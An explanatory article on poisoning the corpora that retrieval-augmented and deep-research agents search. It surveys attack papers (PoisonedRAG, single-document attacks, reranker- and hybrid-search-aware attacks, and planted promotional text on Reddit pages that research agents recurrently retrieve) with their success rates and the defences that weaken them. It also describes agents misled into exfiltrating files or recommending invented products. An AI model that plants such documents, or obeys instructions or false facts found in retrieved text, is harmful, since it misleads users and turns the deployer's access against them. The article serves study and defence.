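# Poisoned documents in the corpora that AI agents search, and limits on which corpora an agent may read

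## How agents search documents and who can write to them

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that searches a body of documents, adds what it finds to its prompt, and then answers or calls a tool, such as a program that sends email or makes payments. The search step predates agents and is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A language model's training data ends at a certain date and leaves out most companies' internal files. Searching when a question comes in can supply the missing information without changing the model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to give a model outside knowledge.

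When an agent searches documents, people who can write to those documents can influence the model. A corpus is the set of documents a search can return, such as a private index, a shared drive, an agent's own notes or the open web. A poisoned document is one that somebody has placed or edited in a corpus to change what a system that retrieves it says or does.

### One question through the pipeline

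Suppose an employee asks a company assistant how much they can spend per night on a hotel in Lisbon.

Before any question arrives, the system cuts each document in the corpus into chunks, short pieces that it indexes and retrieves separately. OpenAI's hosted search service uses chunks of 800 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks, according to the company's *Retrieval* guide. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.

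When the question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too. A component called the retriever then scores the chunks against the question and returns the best *k*. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 gets a similarity of 65%, even though it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words with the question but gets only 28%.

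The notation comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early attack paper. Write D for the corpus, Q for the query and T for a single text in the corpus (here, a chunk). The similarity score is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the models that embed queries and texts, which may be the same model, and Sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The retrieved set E(Q; D) consists of the *k* texts in D with the highest scores. The system's answer is then LLM(Q, E(Q; D)): whatever the language model produces from the question plus those *k* texts.

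Here is the hotel question with a corpus of four documents, each short enough to be one chunk. The scores are made up, and *k* is 3.

| Document | Who can edit it | Similarity to Q | In E(Q; D)? | After reranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lisbon office wiki: where to stay, what you can claim | all staff and some contractors | 0.84 | yes | second |
| Travel policy: nightly limits by city | finance team | 0.79 | yes | first |
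| How to file an expense claim | finance team | 0.61 | yes | dropped |
| Canteen menu | canteen manager | 0.12 | no | – |

The retriever ranks the wiki page above the official policy because the page's wording is closer to how an employee would phrase the question. This is normal behavior for a retriever. Tang and colleagues describe a general mismatch between documents, which contain statements of fact, and queries, which are questions about those facts.

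Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks and keeps the best few. In the example, it puts the policy first and drops the page about claims, so the language model receives two documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes a larger system that retrieves 150 chunks and keeps 20 after reranking. Reranking, combined with keyword matching and a short note of context on each chunk, cut the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 chunks, from 5.7% to 1.9%.

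The score S(Q, T) depends only on the text of the query and the text of the chunk, not on who can edit the document, so a sentence from a contractor gets the same score as the identical sentence from the finance director. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which does the vector search, does not track who owns a document or who may write to it, and that the surrounding system has to handle this. An operator can label files and filter on the labels before searching (OpenAI allows up to 16 labels per file), but somebody has to supply the labels and decide which ones to trust.

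Many systems combine vector search with keyword search, which is better at finding exact strings such as error codes. Some agents skip the index and search the raw files with ordinary text-search commands like grep. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard multi-step search questions. With the same underlying model, replacing a vector retriever with command-line tools raised accuracy from 69% to 80% and cut the cost of the run from $1,440 to $1,016. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) also found that text search beat vector search on questions about long chat histories, though it explicitly makes no general claim about which is better. An agent that uses only text search will find a planted document only if the document matches the strings it searches for, regardless of the document's vector. Poisoning experiments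 have mostly targeted vector retrieval, so the rates at which they got planted documents retrieved may not apply to these agents.

### What an agent adds

The pipeline above runs one search and gives one answer. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, whose steps the designer fixes in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses as it runs whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

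Suppose the employee also asks the assistant to book the hotel. The agent might search for the nightly limit, read the wiki page, look up a hotel the page recommends, compare prices on the web and pay. It words each search itself, and later searches depend on what earlier ones returned. Somebody planting a document can no longer be sure what the query will say, but there are more queries for the document to match, and if the agent retrieves it, the document can affect where the agent looks next.

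*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the agent as a loop that plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates the state and repeats. The tools often need credentials, such as a token for the mail server or access to a payment account. The state can include memory that lasts from one session to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the openings for attack grow with the product of these additions, not their sum. This is figurative, since nobody has measured it, but the paper gives a good example: a file reader and an email sender are each harmless alone, but together they can send a confidential file out of the company.

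An agent's privilege is the data it may read and the actions it may take. The booking agent's privilege includes access to the company's payment account. The contractor who edits the Lisbon wiki page has no such access, but the agent reads that page. By editing the page, an attacker could use the agent's access to do something they couldn't do directly. Dehghantanha lists this as a form of privilege escalation. In a plain question-answering system, a false page leads to a wrong answer, which the employee might still check against the policy. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, contrasts such systems with agents, which may go on to take external actions based on the corrupted state.

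Two terms from computer security describe what can go wrong. Confidentiality means keeping data from those who should not see it. Integrity means keeping untrusted data from influencing what it should not. If the agent emails the payroll file to an outsider, confidentiality has failed. If it books an overpriced hotel because a contractor changed a number, integrity has failed. The two often fail together, because an attacker who wants the payroll file first has to get the agent to act on planted text. (Security people usually add availability. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, include attacks whose only aim is to make a system refuse legitimate questions.)

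### Four kinds of corpus

Corpora differ a lot in who can write to them and in whose agents read the result.

| Corpus | Who can write to it | Who reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curated index | the team that chooses the sources, plus whoever writes those sources | every user of one application |
| Shared workplace store | staff, guests, anyone who can send an email in | each employee's assistant, within that employee's permissions |
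| Agent memory | the agent, from instructions, conversations and things it has read; sometimes other agents | the same agent in later sessions; sometimes other agents |
| Open web | site owners, and on many pages any member of the public | any agent with a web search tool |

A curated index looks like the safest of these. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe a typical one as having sources the operator knows in advance, few people with write access, and usually a single search per query. They think attack papers that simply assume write access to such an index are often unrealistic. *TriShieldRAG* takes the opposite view and assumes that several parties can write to the corpus because it includes a wiki, a web crawl or user uploads.

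Both can be right, since "curated" corpora differ in how many people can write to them. Few people can write to an index of a firm's signed contracts, but an index built from a copy of Wikipedia has as many writers as Wikipedia does, however carefully the operator guards the server. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *DenialRAG* (2026) also lists enterprise wikis and knowledge imported from third parties as content a deployer doesn't fully control. Insiders can still write to a private index.

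Microsoft 365 Copilot is a well-documented example of search over a shared workplace store. Microsoft builds an organisation-wide index from text files on SharePoint, its document-sharing service, and a personal index that covers a user's own mailbox. New documents on sites that two or more people can open enter the organisation-wide index daily, while changes to documents already in it take effect immediately. Connectors can also bring in material from outside systems. Copilot shows each user only what that user already has permission to view.

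That permission check protects confidentiality but does much less for integrity, because it checks who may read a document but not who wrote it. If a contractor shares a file with the finance director, the director's assistant may retrieve it because the director is allowed to open it. The possible writers also include people outside the organisation. Microsoft notes that an organisation can grant permissions to outsiders, for example through shared channels in Teams, and anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to their mailbox.

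An agent writes most of its own memory, which makes memory unusual among the corpora it searches. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four ways for content to get in: the user asks the agent to store it, the system summarises a conversation, the agent observes something in its environment, or another agent shares it. The user directly controls only the first. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to try to add content about themselves to assistants' memories.

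It is easy to put a document on the open web, because the public can write to pages with user-generated content, such as forum threads and wikis, with an account at most. Getting an agent to retrieve the document is harder. Zhang and colleagues stress that a search is not guaranteed to return any particular page, however relevant, and that results are harder to predict because the agent words its own searches. Getting a document into a private index is hard, but once there it is easier to retrieve because it competes with far fewer others.

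### Two kinds of poison and one measure of success

If the contractor wanted to misuse the Lisbon wiki page, they could change the nightly limit to a wrong number. This is false-fact poison, which states something untrue and contains no instruction. They could instead add text that tells the assistant to do something, such as send a file somewhere. This is instruction poison, which contains commands addressed to the model. Much of the literature calls it indirect prompt injection.

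Instruction poison works when the model fails to separate the text it is reading from the instructions it is meant to follow. False-fact poison works even if the model separates them perfectly, because the purpose of retrieval is to use information from the documents. A checker can also flag a command in a hotel guide without knowing anything about hotels, but it needs another source to recognize a false fact.

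Researchers usually report an attack success rate: the share of targeted queries on which the system gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. In the notation above, let G be the set of planted texts, Q₁ to Q_M the targeted queries and R₁ to R_M the answers the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues then have the attacker maximise

(1/M) · Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't. D ∪ G is the corpus with the planted texts added.

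These rates are hard to compare, partly because the success rate of a "targeted" attack covers only the queries the attacker picked. A rate of 90% on those queries may be no guide to the rest of the traffic. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 33 study attacks whose target is fixed beforehand, and the others study attacks on future queries or records that the attacker can't list in advance.

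Success rates can also differ in their denominator. Zhang and colleagues record separately how often the altered text reaches the agent and how often the final report then mentions what the attacker was promoting. If, hypothetically, the text reaches the agent in 60% of runs and the report mentions the promoted item in half of those, the success rate is 30% over all runs and 50% over the runs in which the text reached the agent. Both figures are legitimate, but comparing a conditional rate from one paper with an overall rate from another is misleading.

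### How this differs from poisoning training data

"Data poisoning" more often refers to an attacker planting text in the material used to train a model, which affects the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Corpus poisoning does not change the weights. *DenialRAG* describes an attacker who works through the data layer, without access to the weights, the system prompt, the retriever's parameters or the servers. Zou and colleagues see this as a practical advantage for the attacker, since it is easy to edit a wiki but difficult to interfere with the training of a model from Google or Meta.

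It also helps the defender. Once G is removed from D ∪ G, the retriever returns E(Q; D) again, without anyone retraining the retriever or the model. However, OpenAI warns that search results may include content from a removed file for a short time after deletion.

But removing the document stops only its direct effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that an injection affects one session in a system without memory, but that an agent with memory can carry it into later ones. Fixing the wiki page doesn't cancel the booking the agent has already made. And if the agent noted the false hotel limit for next time, or quoted it in a report that is now on the shared drive, the number is still in a corpus.

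## What a planted document must do to change an answer

A planted document can change an answer only if the retriever returns it and the language model then relies on it. Some early work tested only the retrieval step. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) added passages to the 2.6 million in the corpus for Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They counted an attack as successful if at least one added passage appeared in the top 20 results for a question they hadn't used to prepare the passages.

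The results depended heavily on the retriever. With Contriever, which learns from text without labelled examples, one planted passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of questions. With DPR, which learns from pairs of questions and correct passages, one planted passage reached the top 20 for none of the questions, and 50 passages did so for 18.8%. With 500 passages, all the single-vector retrievers in the comparison failed on at least half of the questions.

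No language model read these results, and the passages looked unnatural enough that a simple filter could catch many of them. Zou and colleagues later planted passages made with the same method and had Google's PaLM 2 answer from whatever the retriever returned. The planted passages made up 99% of what the model read, but it gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions.

### The two conditions

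PoisonedRAG, an attack from Zou and colleagues, targets both steps. The attacker picks some questions and a wrong answer for each, and can add N texts per question to the corpus. The attacker can't read the corpus, and can't inspect or query the language model. In the black-box version, the attacker can't inspect or query the retriever either. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic whenever a system uses a retriever that anyone can download, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

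The attacker tries to maximise the success rate defined earlier. The planted texts G enter that formula only through E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G), the texts that the retriever returns. The paper derives two conditions from it for a planted text P, aimed at question Q and wrong answer R:

- Retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ G). The retriever returns the text for the question.
- Generation condition: LLM(Q, {P}) = R. The model gives the wrong answer when P is the only text it reads.

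The retrieval condition is logically necessary. If no planted text makes the top *k*, then E(Q; D ∪ G) = E(Q; D), and the model gets the same prompt as it would without the attack. In the hotel example, *k* was 3 and the third-best document scored 0.61, so a planted page about Lisbon hotels that scored 0.60 would not reach the model, whatever nightly limit the attacker wrote on it.

The generation condition is more of a working rule. A text that can't mislead the model on its own is unlikely to do so alongside correct ones. There could be exceptions, such as two planted pages that together imply a wrong limit that neither states. A text can also meet both conditions and still fail, because the search results probably include the real travel policy and the model may base its answer on that instead.

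Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with attacks that weren't designed to meet both conditions. Each attack planted five texts per question and the retriever returned five, so the "share" columns show the fraction of retrieved texts that the attacker planted. HotpotQA is a benchmark whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Aim of the planted texts | Share, Natural Questions | Success, Natural Questions | Share, HotpotQA | Success, HotpotQA |
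| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| match the question, with no answer | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| sway the model, ignoring retrieval | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| state the false answer, ignoring retrieval | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| command the model to give the answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box: meet both conditions | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Planted texts that matched the question but offered no answer filled the model's context but almost never changed its answer. The search never retrieved texts that were tuned only to sway the model.

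Plain false statements succeeded every time on HotpotQA, slightly more often than PoisonedRAG, because the retriever returned nearly all of them. HotpotQA questions tend to name several specific people or things, so almost any text on the subject may be a close match.

### What the 97% measures

The best-known result is a 97% attack success rate on Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones. None of the comparison attacks exceeded 69%. These results are now dated because the answering models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, and the basic pipeline had no reranker.

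The 99% success rate on HotpotQA was measured when the model read almost nothing but planted text. When Zou and colleagues raised *k*, the number of texts retrieved, to 50 and still planted five, about a tenth of the context came from the attacker. Success fell to 41%, which is still high for such a small share of the context.

The team tested the attack on 100 questions per dataset, all with short factual answers, and counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. When the team checked GPT-4's outputs by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%. Without any attack, the default system answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly.

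Zou and colleagues tested whether the attack still works when an agent words its own searches. Rewording each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. They also attacked an agent built with ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO, a benchmark of Bing searches, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% against the ordinary pipeline. This agent could only search or finish, so the experiment doesn't cover tools that act on the outside world.

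The black-box texts were retrieved for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers. An operator who monitors overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

### Chunking and reranking

The PoisonedRAG experiments indexed each planted text whole and passed the retrieved texts straight to the model. Many deployed systems split documents into chunks before indexing and rerank the results after retrieval. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both stages in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* and found that older attacks mostly stopped working.

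To measure the effect of chunking, they define a signal retention rate. For a planted document P and its chunks c,

SRR = max S(Q, c) / S(Q, P)

which is the similarity score of the best chunk divided by the score of the whole document. A value near 1 means that some chunk matches the question about as well as the full document did. With chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG and 0.297 and 0.343 for two newer attacks. Nie and colleagues put the level at which rerankers reliably keep a chunk at 0.70, and every document from these three attacks fell below it.

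But 128 characters is only about 20 words. OpenAI's default chunk size of 800 tokens is many times longer, and Zou and colleagues describe their planted texts as a few hundred tokens long, so a system with that default would rarely split one. At 512 characters, the largest size Nie and colleagues tried, the medians were back to around 0.7. The reranker is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than chunking in many real systems.

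Chunking and reranking together cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 84–93% to 12–17% across three datasets and six models. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack to get past both stages, and it succeeded 89–96% of the time in the same pipeline. Their main setting assumes the attacker has open models from the same family as the target's reranker, but not the reranker itself. Smaller chunks reduced the new attack's success rate somewhat, to 80–86% at 128 characters, or 70–77% if the system embedded the whole document before dividing it.

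These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text and tables don't always agree. For example, the drop from removing one component of the adapted attack is 19 percentage points in the text but about 49 in the table.

A second study supports the main finding. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers on ordinary questions and passages, with no examples of attacks. The retriever fetched 100 candidates and the reranker kept five. On Natural Questions, with Llama3-8B writing the answers, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%.

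Yang and colleagues attribute this to their rerankers, which process the question and the passage together, unlike a vector retriever, and so can more easily detect an incoherent passage. The pipeline also normalised the candidates before reranking, to cancel an advantage that planted texts often get from matching the question's wording. The result applies to normalisation and reranking combined, so an operator who only adds a reranker may see less benefit.

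On Natural Questions, reranking cut instruction poison from 67.2% to 2.4%, but plain false statements only from 37.0% to 27.6%. This is probably because rerankers favor passages that answer the question, and a false statement can still do that.

Yang and colleagues restate the retrieval condition so that the planted text must be in the final set the reranker passes to the model. Their own attack, built to meet this condition, reached 72.2% in the same setup when the attacker had the reranker's parameters and 63.0% when the attacker had no access to any component. Fetching more candidates gave some protection, with the no-access version falling from 76.4% when the retriever fetched 40 candidates to 63.0% when it fetched 100.

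Both papers introduce a new attack, so their authors have some reason to show the older attacks doing badly. Still, the two teams used different rerankers and both saw large drops. Success rates from retriever-only tests therefore probably overstate how well the older attacks would work against a system with a good reranker. Those rates are also a poor guide to what an attacker who expects a reranker could do.

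### Keyword search and a change of corpus

Systems that mix vector search with keyword search pose a different problem for the attacker. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested such a hybrid using BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rarer words more weight. The combined score was

score(Q, T) = α · v(Q, T) + (1 − α) · b(Q, T)

where v is the vector similarity and b the BM25 score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for every query.

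Thornton's attack plants documents in pairs, and a pair counts as retrieved if both documents reach the top five. In a corpus of 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum, vector search alone retrieved 19 of 50 pairs (38%). Hybrid search, which combines vector and keyword search, retrieved none, whether the weighting α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A document tuned to match a query's vector may not contain the words that keyword search looks for. Zhong and colleagues had earlier found that passages tuned for Contriever, a vector search model, worked against BM25, a keyword search method, on 0% of questions.

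Thornton then let the attacker target both scores at once, and the attack succeeded 20–44% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 38% for vector search, though Thornton compares them and concludes that hybrid search makes attacks significantly harder. The 38% counts every pair that the search returned, while the 20–44% counts only those that also mostly stayed out of the results for harmless queries. If we count only whether the search returned the pair, the adapted attack scored 100% against hybrid search. The original attack scored only 6% against vector search on the stricter measure. The adapted runs also used a sample of just 2,000 documents, so the planted pairs had much less competition. On this corpus, hybrid search stopped attacks that ignored keywords, but the experiment doesn't show how much it hinders an attacker who plans for it.

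Even the first result may not hold on other corpora. Thornton ran 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and both hybrid search and vector search returned the planted pair every time. The paper reports this as 0% success because the documents also turned up for harmless queries, so the attacks failed its stealth requirement. The 0% therefore doesn't mean that hybrid search protects an operator from planted documents.

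Yang and colleagues replaced the vector retriever with BM25, a keyword search method, and kept the reranker. The success rate of their strongest attack fell from 72.2% to 48.6% on Natural Questions, but only from 72.8% to 67.6% on HotpotQA. Keyword search seems to be more effective against texts tuned to one retriever's vectors than against texts that read like an ordinary answer to the question.

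Results appear to conflict on whether poisoned documents prepared for one corpus work in another. Thornton tested three scenarios on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Poisoned documents prepared for other corpora were never retrieved, while those prepared with the vendor system's embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. But the vendor system used a different embedding model from the earlier tests, so both the corpus and the retriever had changed.

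Zhong and colleagues varied the corpus and the retriever separately. When they kept Contriever and changed the corpus, 50 passages prepared on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and for at least 69.6% on each of the other seven corpora. When they changed the retriever instead, success fell below 0.5%, even between two versions of Contriever. The retriever therefore seems to matter much more than the corpus for this kind of attack, and keeping the embedding model secret would help against it. But the black-box version of PoisonedRAG doesn't require knowledge of the retriever, and its success rate on Natural Questions was 95–97% with all three retrievers that Zou and colleagues tried.

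### One document per question

An attacker who can edit only one wiki page would find it hard to plant five texts per question. With one planted text and *k* = 5, the model also reads four texts that the attacker didn't write, so the generation condition predicts success less reliably.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that plant a single document, using Contriever with no reranker and 100 questions from each of three datasets. PoisonedRAG, limited to one document, succeeded on 44–67% of the Natural Questions items, depending on the model. The paper's own attack averaged 77.8% over six models, with 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 87.0% on HotpotQA. Rewording the questions made little difference, but three rounds of related conversation before the question had a larger effect. With GPT-3.5, success on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%, perhaps because the conversation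 contained evidence for the right answer.

The team also tested how well correct documents protect a model from false ones. They chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and gave the models a mix of correct and false documents. When the false documents were genuine ones with the answer swapped, GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time with half of the documents correct, and 2.5% with three-quarters correct. With more persuasive versions of the false documents, the rates were 55.5% and 46.1%, so a correct majority gave GPT-4o much less protection.

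*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) also limit the attacker to one document. The success of the first paper's attack depends heavily on the pipeline. Yang and colleagues tested its two variants with five planted texts per question. Without a reranker, both succeeded on about 85% of Natural Questions items. With a reranker, their success rates were 3.0% and 27.2%.

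In the lab, one planted document can be enough to change an answer even when the system uses a reranker. Yang and colleagues' strongest attack, which used one planted document and had access to the reranker's parameters, reached 58.6% on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO. Both results were higher than PoisonedRAG's with five planted documents.

### The models and corpora behind these results

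| Study | Corpora | Models that wrote the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and seven others | none |
| Zou and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO; a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2, Vicuna |
| Chang and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V3 |
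| Nie and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, three 7B models |
| Yang and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Thornton | Security Stack Exchange, FEVER, one vendor's documentation | GPT-5.3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 |

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, though the models Thornton tested come closest. Thornton put the planted pair directly into the context with five harmless documents, so the experiment tests only whether the model's answer follows the planted pair. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the gap between the first two could easily be due to chance.

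Thornton counted an attack as successful when automatic text matching found attack instructions in the output. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs and found safety violations in only 1 of Claude's 15 and 5 of GPT-5.3's. Claude may often have described the planted text without endorsing it. The planted text was also dangerous security advice, which safety training teaches models to avoid, and a wrong hotel limit wouldn't trigger the same caution.

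There is a little evidence that stronger models resist planted documents better. In the Yang experiments with the MiniLM reranker, the larger of two Llama 3 models and the larger of two Qwen2.5 models were each harder to fool on all three datasets. On Natural Questions, the strongest attack succeeded 83.4% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 67.2% against the 14-billion-parameter one. Chang and colleagues saw no such pattern across OpenAI's models. Their attack succeeded on 74% of Natural Questions items with GPT-3.5 and 81% with GPT-4o. Neither comparison is enough to predict how a model several generations newer would perform.

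Most of these experiments also used older retrievers (Contriever, ANCE or DPR, all published by 2021). How often a newer embedding model would return the same texts is an open question.

The choice of questions may understate how dangerous the attacks are for a company. Natural Questions and HotpotQA cover public facts, many of which a strong model has already learned in training, and Chang and colleagues found that models favour retrieved text that agrees with what they have learned. A company's nightly hotel limit isn't in the training data, so if only the planted page gives a figure, the model has nothing to compare it with.

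## Planted text on public pages that research agents read

In most experiments so far, the attacker knew which question the user would ask, and the retriever ran one search over a fixed collection of documents. A deep-research agent instead takes a broad question, searches the web many times and writes a report with citations.

A research agent words its own searches and no page is sure to come up, so it is much harder for an attacker to plan for the agent to retrieve a planted page. Only the search company knows how it ranks pages, and repeated searches also bring in other pages, which may contradict the planted one. It is reasonable to expect the open web to be harder to poison than a company wiki.

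Zhang and colleagues found that this protection is weaker than it looks. An agent's searches about a topic tend to return some of the same pages regardless of wording, and the public can add text to some of those pages.

### The same pages keep coming back

The team ran 176 questions through three open deep-research systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fell into 11 clusters, on subjects such as antivirus software, dating apps, restaurants and cryptocurrency. The team counted pages from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, as user-generated content. These pages made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses the systems retrieved, and more than half of them were on Reddit.

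To see whether the same pages kept appearing, the team defined the recurrence of a page u over a set of questions 𝒬 as

ρ(u; 𝒬) = (1/|𝒬|) · Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

where R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. In other words, ρ is the share of the questions that bring up the page. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for all 11 questions in its cluster. STORM and Co-STORM, which used the same search service, had 37 of these recurring pages in common.

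Some of this recurrence comes from the test's design, because each cluster consists of one to three starting questions plus ten rewordings of each by a language model. The result is good evidence that rewording a question doesn't change the pages much, but weaker evidence that different questions on the same subject return the same pages. The team also picked topics where it expected a lot of user-generated content and where manipulation could do harm, but almost no user-generated pages recurred for questions about weight-loss supplements.

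For commercial products, the team could see only which pages the final reports cited. Of the 5,157 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% were to user-generated content, and in every cluster it cited at least one such page for several questions. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to user-generated content. Either system may have read pages that it didn't cite, so these counts are lower bounds on how many user-generated pages it read.

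OpenAI's other search tools may behave differently. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT took six of its eight citations from a single subreddit (a Reddit topic forum). Mohanadasan found that ChatGPT was citing Reddit less than before, but that this depended heavily on the question.

### How often the planted text reached the report

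Zhang and colleagues put a program between each open system and the search service, and posted no planted text online. When a search returned a page they had selected, the program added their text to the result before the agent saw it. Otherwise the program did nothing, so the attack still depended on the agent finding the page by itself. The text promoted an invented product or service and contained no instructions.

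In the main test, the agent saw only the short snippet that a search engine shows under each result, about 25 words long, and the planted text added about 13 more. These are the results with one altered page per cluster:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Exposure: a search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
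| Citation: the report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention: the report named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, counting only exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Let E be the event that a run was exposed and M the event that the report mentioned the item. In general,

Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E] + Pr[not E] · Pr[M | not E]

The items were invented, and no report named one without exposure, so the last term is zero and Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E]. For STORM, this gives 0.762 × 0.486 ≈ 0.37, which matches the 37.1% in the table.

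In the paper's results table, 38–51% is the share of exposed runs in which the report mentioned the attacker's item. Over all runs, the share is 22–37%. The abstract instead describes 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the attacker's text.

Zhang and colleagues call exposure the bottleneck. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time a search returned it. But in all three systems, mentions were limited more by whether exposed reports included the item, and about half or more of those reports left it out.

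Altering more pages usually helped the attacker. STORM mentioned the item in 45.8% of reports with three altered pages, and in 51.4% with planted text across a whole subreddit or similar section of a site. OmniThink's rate rose from 21.7% to 32.8% and then fell to 20.0%, even though exposure kept rising. Zhang and colleagues think OmniThink resists better because it splits the results into chunks and keeps only the three that best match each section of the report.

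The effect also depended on the topic. When exposed to the planted text, Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of runs but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30%. For STORM, the rates were 100% and 0%. The team suspects that models trust unfamiliar cryptocurrencies less than unfamiliar roadside-assistance companies.

In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets. The planted text was longer, about 130 words, but made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. The agents mentioned the item in 52.5% of exposed runs with Co-STORM, 40.6% with STORM and 29.7% with OmniThink. The paper describes these rates as close to the snippet results, but it compares three altered pages in this test with one in the snippet test. With three altered pages in both, the rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower for whole threads. Reading more of the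 genuine text on a page therefore seems to help somewhat.

The team later ran a test with more varied questions, 460 of them adapted from real forum posts about medical supplements. Co-STORM was exposed to the altered page in 21.5% of runs, about a third of its rate in the main test, and recommended a compound that doesn't exist in 10%. Once exposed, it mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier 50.6%. The overall rate therefore fell almost entirely because agents found the altered page less often, and an attacker facing varied questions would probably do worse than the main test suggests.

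Two other features of the experiment may have made the attack look stronger than it would be today. The team used records of the agents' own searches, which an outsider normally can't see, to choose which pages to alter. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports. However, simple detectors didn't reliably catch the planted text.

The team couldn't test the attack on OpenAI's or Google's products, because the searches run on the companies' servers. Testing them would have required publishing false text and waiting for search engines to index it, which the team considered unethical. The team also didn't measure how long planted comments would survive moderation.

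### False evidence that looks well supported

A promotional sentence in a forum thread is weak evidence. Two other 2026 studies tested how agents handle false documents that look more credible.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and added them to what the agents could retrieve. They tested two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. A run counted as a failure only if the report endorsed the false conclusion as its own. This never happened without false documents. It happened in 54.7% of reports on average with one false document and in 61.0% with three. Using five made no further difference.

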